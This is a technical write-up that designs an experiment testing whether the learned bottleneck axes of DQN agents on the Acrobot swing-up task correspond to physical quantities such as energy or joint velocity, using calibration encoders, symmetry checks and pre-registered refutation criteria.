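An arm hanging at rest has E = −19.6. At the goal line E is at least 4.9, the energy of an arm at rest with its first link horizontal and its second pointing straight up. The agent therefore has to add about 24.5 joules. Torque adds energy at the rate τθ̇₂, and τ is never more than 1, so the middle joint has to turn through at least 24.5 radians in the direction of the torque, or nearly four full turns. A single push can't do that, so the agent has to build up energy over several swings, during which the angles and the tip height go back and forth.

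Control engineers have long used energy for this reason. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes looking at a system's energy as a pervasive trick for controlling machines with fewer motors than joints. In *Control of Underactuated Mechanical Systems Using Switching and Saturation*, Spong and Praly (1997) swing the second link in phase with the first, so that each swing of the first link is larger than the one before. They then switch to another controller to balance the arm, a step the reinforcement learning task doesn't require. *From gymnastics to virtual nonholonomic constraints* (2024) describes a controller that adds energy when the system is below a target level and removes it when the system is above.

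An agent may not need to represent energy in order to act. The term that Spong and Praly use to pump energy into the Acrobot depends only on θ̇₁, capped at a maximum. In the simulator, applying torque in the direction of θ̇₂ is enough to keep E from falling. But a DQN agent also has to predict how many steps are left, and the amount of energy still needed is useful for that prediction.

This suggests a hypothesis for k = 2, with one direction for energy and another for θ̇₂. It would explain why one number isn't enough, since an arm and its mirror image have the same energy but need opposite torques. The hypothesis could easily be wrong, though, because the reward favours the fastest swing-up. *Swinging Up a Pendulum by Energy Control* (Åström and Furuta, 1996) compares energy control with minimum-time strategies, and the value of a minimum-time strategy need not follow energy closely.

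### The agents and their heads

The test needs at least ten training runs each for k = 2 and k = 4, using Todorov and Sabatelli's public code. Each run lasts 500,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99. Four numbers are enough to give every Acrobot state its own point, even if both joints turn through full circles, so any merging of states at k = 4 comes from training, not from too few dimensions.

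Before training, the researcher should count the head's parameters to find out what the code puts between the projection and the Q-values, because the published settings leave this unclear. With k = 2 and three actions, a purely linear head has 9 parameters, and a head with a hidden layer of 64 units has 387. If the head is linear, the axes only re-express the Q-values, so the test can only show whether the Q-values themselves follow one of the candidates. If the head has the hidden layer, the full test applies.

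The right control depends on k. The usual baseline for a DQN agent predicts a factor from all its Q-values. At k = 2, however, the three Q-values are computed from two numbers and usually determine both, with either type of head, so the axes would add no information to this baseline. The highest Q-value, V, is a better control in that case. At k = 4, all three Q-values can serve as the baseline.

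### Two samples of states

The visited sample comes from greedy play, as in the published plots. Several hundred episodes are better than a few long recordings because all episodes start within 0.1 of hanging at rest and probably look much alike. The researcher should keep each episode whole when splitting the data.

For the uniform sample, the researcher should draw all four variables evenly between −π and π, bounds that the simulator's reset function accepts. These states have an average energy of about 8 joules. Drawing from the simulator's full range, where the velocity limits are ±4π and ±9π, would give an average of about 259 joules, more than ten times what the swing-up has to add. About 18% of the draws between −π and π are already above the goal line, so the researcher should discard them.

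An axis can score differently on the two samples. During a successful swing-up, energy, value and time all rise together, so an axis that follows any of them seems to follow the others. In the uniform sample, these quantities don't always rise together. For example, a straight arm at rest 75.5° from the vertical has E = −4.9 and a tip height of −0.5. A straight arm passing through the bottom at 2.56 radians per second has the same energy but a tip height of −2. The uniform sample also contains many states that the agent never saw in training, where the encoder's output may be arbitrary, so a low score there doesn't show that an axis is meaningless during play.

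### Two scores for each axis

Predicting each candidate from each axis isn't enough here, because any continuous function from a circle to a line gives at least two angles the same value, so no continuous axis can identify an angle that covers the full circle. For example, an axis equal to cos θ₁ depends only on the first angle, but it can't distinguish θ₁ from −θ₁.

The test predicts in both directions between the axis and each candidate. A candidate's naming score is the R² on held-out states of a flexible regressor that predicts the axis from that candidate alone. For example, if the axis is cos θ₁, the first angle has a naming score of 1. The reading score is the R² for predicting the candidate from the axis. A high naming score means that the axis depends mostly on that candidate. If the reading score is also high, the candidate can be recovered from the axis.

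The symmetries in the table of candidates also allow a check without a regressor. Every state in the uniform sample belongs to a group of four: the state, its mirror image, and both of these with their velocities reversed. All four have the same energy and tip height. An axis that holds energy must therefore give them the same number, so the within-group share of its variance must be 0. For an axis that holds θ̇₂, this share is 1. A value axis falls somewhere in between, because reversing the velocities usually changes the number of steps left. The agent may never reach the reversed states, so failing this check is weaker evidence than passing it.

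### Calibration

A low score could mean that the axes are uninterpretable or that the test can't detect what they encode. Running the test on encoders with known contents can distinguish these possibilities. These encoders should all use the agents' architecture.

The most important control is an encoder trained with supervision to output energy on one axis and θ̇₂ on the other, both scaled to a variance of 1. The test has to identify both correctly. This encoder also helps show whether the architecture has enough capacity. If it can fit energy with an R² of only 0.8, the same architecture probably won't produce a clean energy axis as a by-product of learning Q-values. A second supervised encoder should output the two angular velocities, to check that the test also works on raw variables.

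The next case is the energy encoder rotated by 30°. In the uniform sample, extended to complete groups of four, the first axis should have a naming score of 0.75 for energy, with 25% of its variance within groups. The rotation search should recover the 30° angle. A swirled copy of the same encoder serves as a test case with a known warp, and an encoder with energy on both axes serves as one with a known merger. An encoder trained to output V on both axes is the reference case for pure value.

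Untrained encoders are the last case. Velocities between −π and π vary much more than sines and cosines. If an encoder gave all six observations weights of equal size, each velocity would account for 38% of an axis's variance and each sine or cosine for only 6%. With random weights, some axes will look like fairly good velocity axes. Untrained encoders take almost no compute to make, so the researcher can make 200 of them and give them the same states as the trained agents.

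### The order of the tests

1. Check that the agents perform as well as agents without a bottleneck, that E is constant at zero torque, and what the head contains.
2. Run every calibration encoder through the steps below, and stop if any of them gets the wrong explanation.
3. Compute the naming and reading scores of all seven candidates on the agents' own axes, for both samples, and the naming score of V.
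4. Search for the best rotation on half of the states and score it on the other half. One angle is enough at k = 2. At k = 4 there are six, which calls for a numerical search from several starting points.
5. Fit a linear probe and then a flexible one to all the axes together.
6. Measure how much of each axis's variance lies within the groups of four.
7. Compare the results across training runs.

The order matters because each of steps 3 to 5 gives the predictor more freedom, and the explanation depends on which step first produces high scores. The table below applies to one candidate at a time, because an agent could represent energy along a clean axis but merge states that differ in θ₁.

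| Result | Explanation | Calibration case |
|---|---|---|
| A raw variable has a naming score of at least 0.95 on an axis, in both samples | Aligned axis | Encoder trained on the two velocities |
| No raw variable reaches 0.95, but energy or tip height does, and groups of four share nearly the same number | Derived variable | Encoder trained on energy and θ̇₂ |
| The agent's own axes score low, but a rotation reaches 0.95, with a different angle in each run | Rotated code | Energy encoder rotated by 30° |
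| No rotation or linear probe is enough, but a flexible probe on all axes recovers the candidate | Warped code | Swirled energy encoder |
| Even a flexible probe on all axes fails | Merged states | Encoder with energy on both axes |
| V predicts the axis as well as the best candidate does | Value on another scale | Encoder trained on V |
| Scores are high on visited states and low on uniform ones, and untrained encoders do as well on the visited states | Artefact of sampling | Untrained encoders |

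Where two rows fit, the lower one takes priority, because value and sampling can both produce what looks like a meaningful axis. If a linear probe succeeds but no rotation does, the code is sheared or unevenly stretched. The k = 4 agents help explain a merger at k = 2. If they preserve the candidate, k = 2 was probably too small to represent it. If they lose it too, computing the Q-values probably doesn't require it.

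Scores may also be high only on visited states because training has given the axis a meaning that holds only where the agent plays. This is the explanation if untrained encoders score much lower on those states. Collecting states after a few random torques in the middle of an episode would show how quickly the meaning stops holding outside them.

The value row looks most likely for visited states, because the shapes in the published k = 2 plots are so thin that an axis could track little besides value.

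### What would refute the claim

A single candidate, other than steps to the goal, would refute Todorov and Sabatelli's claim about the axes if it met three conditions in at least eight of the ten k = 2 runs:

- Its naming score on one of the agent's own axes is at least 0.95 in both samples.
- The naming score of V on that axis is at least 0.1 lower in the uniform sample.
- Its naming score exceeds what a search over untrained encoders produces.

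If all three conditions hold for visited states but the first fails elsewhere, the claim fails for the plotted states but not for the encoder in general. A rotated code wouldn't refute the claim, but it would show that the manifold has nameable directions that don't align with the axes. If every calibration case passes and none of the seven candidates does, the claim holds relative to those candidates.

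The test requires eight runs out of ten because a random rotation can align an axis with a candidate by chance. If the orientation is random, one of the two axes reaches 0.95 for a perfectly represented candidate in about 29% of runs. The chance of this happening in at least seven of ten runs is 0.8% for a single candidate, but could be as high as 5.7% for at least one of the seven candidates. Requiring at least eight runs lowers these figures to 0.12% and 0.8%.

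An axis can get a high naming score by luck for reasons other than rotation, so the researcher compares it with the untrained encoders. For each of the 200, the researcher computes the naming scores of all the candidates on both axes and keeps the highest. A trained axis has to beat the 95th percentile of these maxima. Every untrained encoder goes through the same search, so a longer list of candidates raises the threshold. An ordinary significance test wouldn't be enough because, with 10,000 states, almost any real correlation is significant, however weak. The usual remedy of exchanging labels between whole episodes doesn't work well either, because Acrobot episodes are so similar that the wrong episode's labels may fit almost as well as the right ones.

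Someone who sees the plots will probably think of an eighth candidate, such as the phase of the swing or the angular momentum. The original runs can't confirm a candidate that was chosen by looking at them. Testing it requires ten new runs, with its formula written down before they start.
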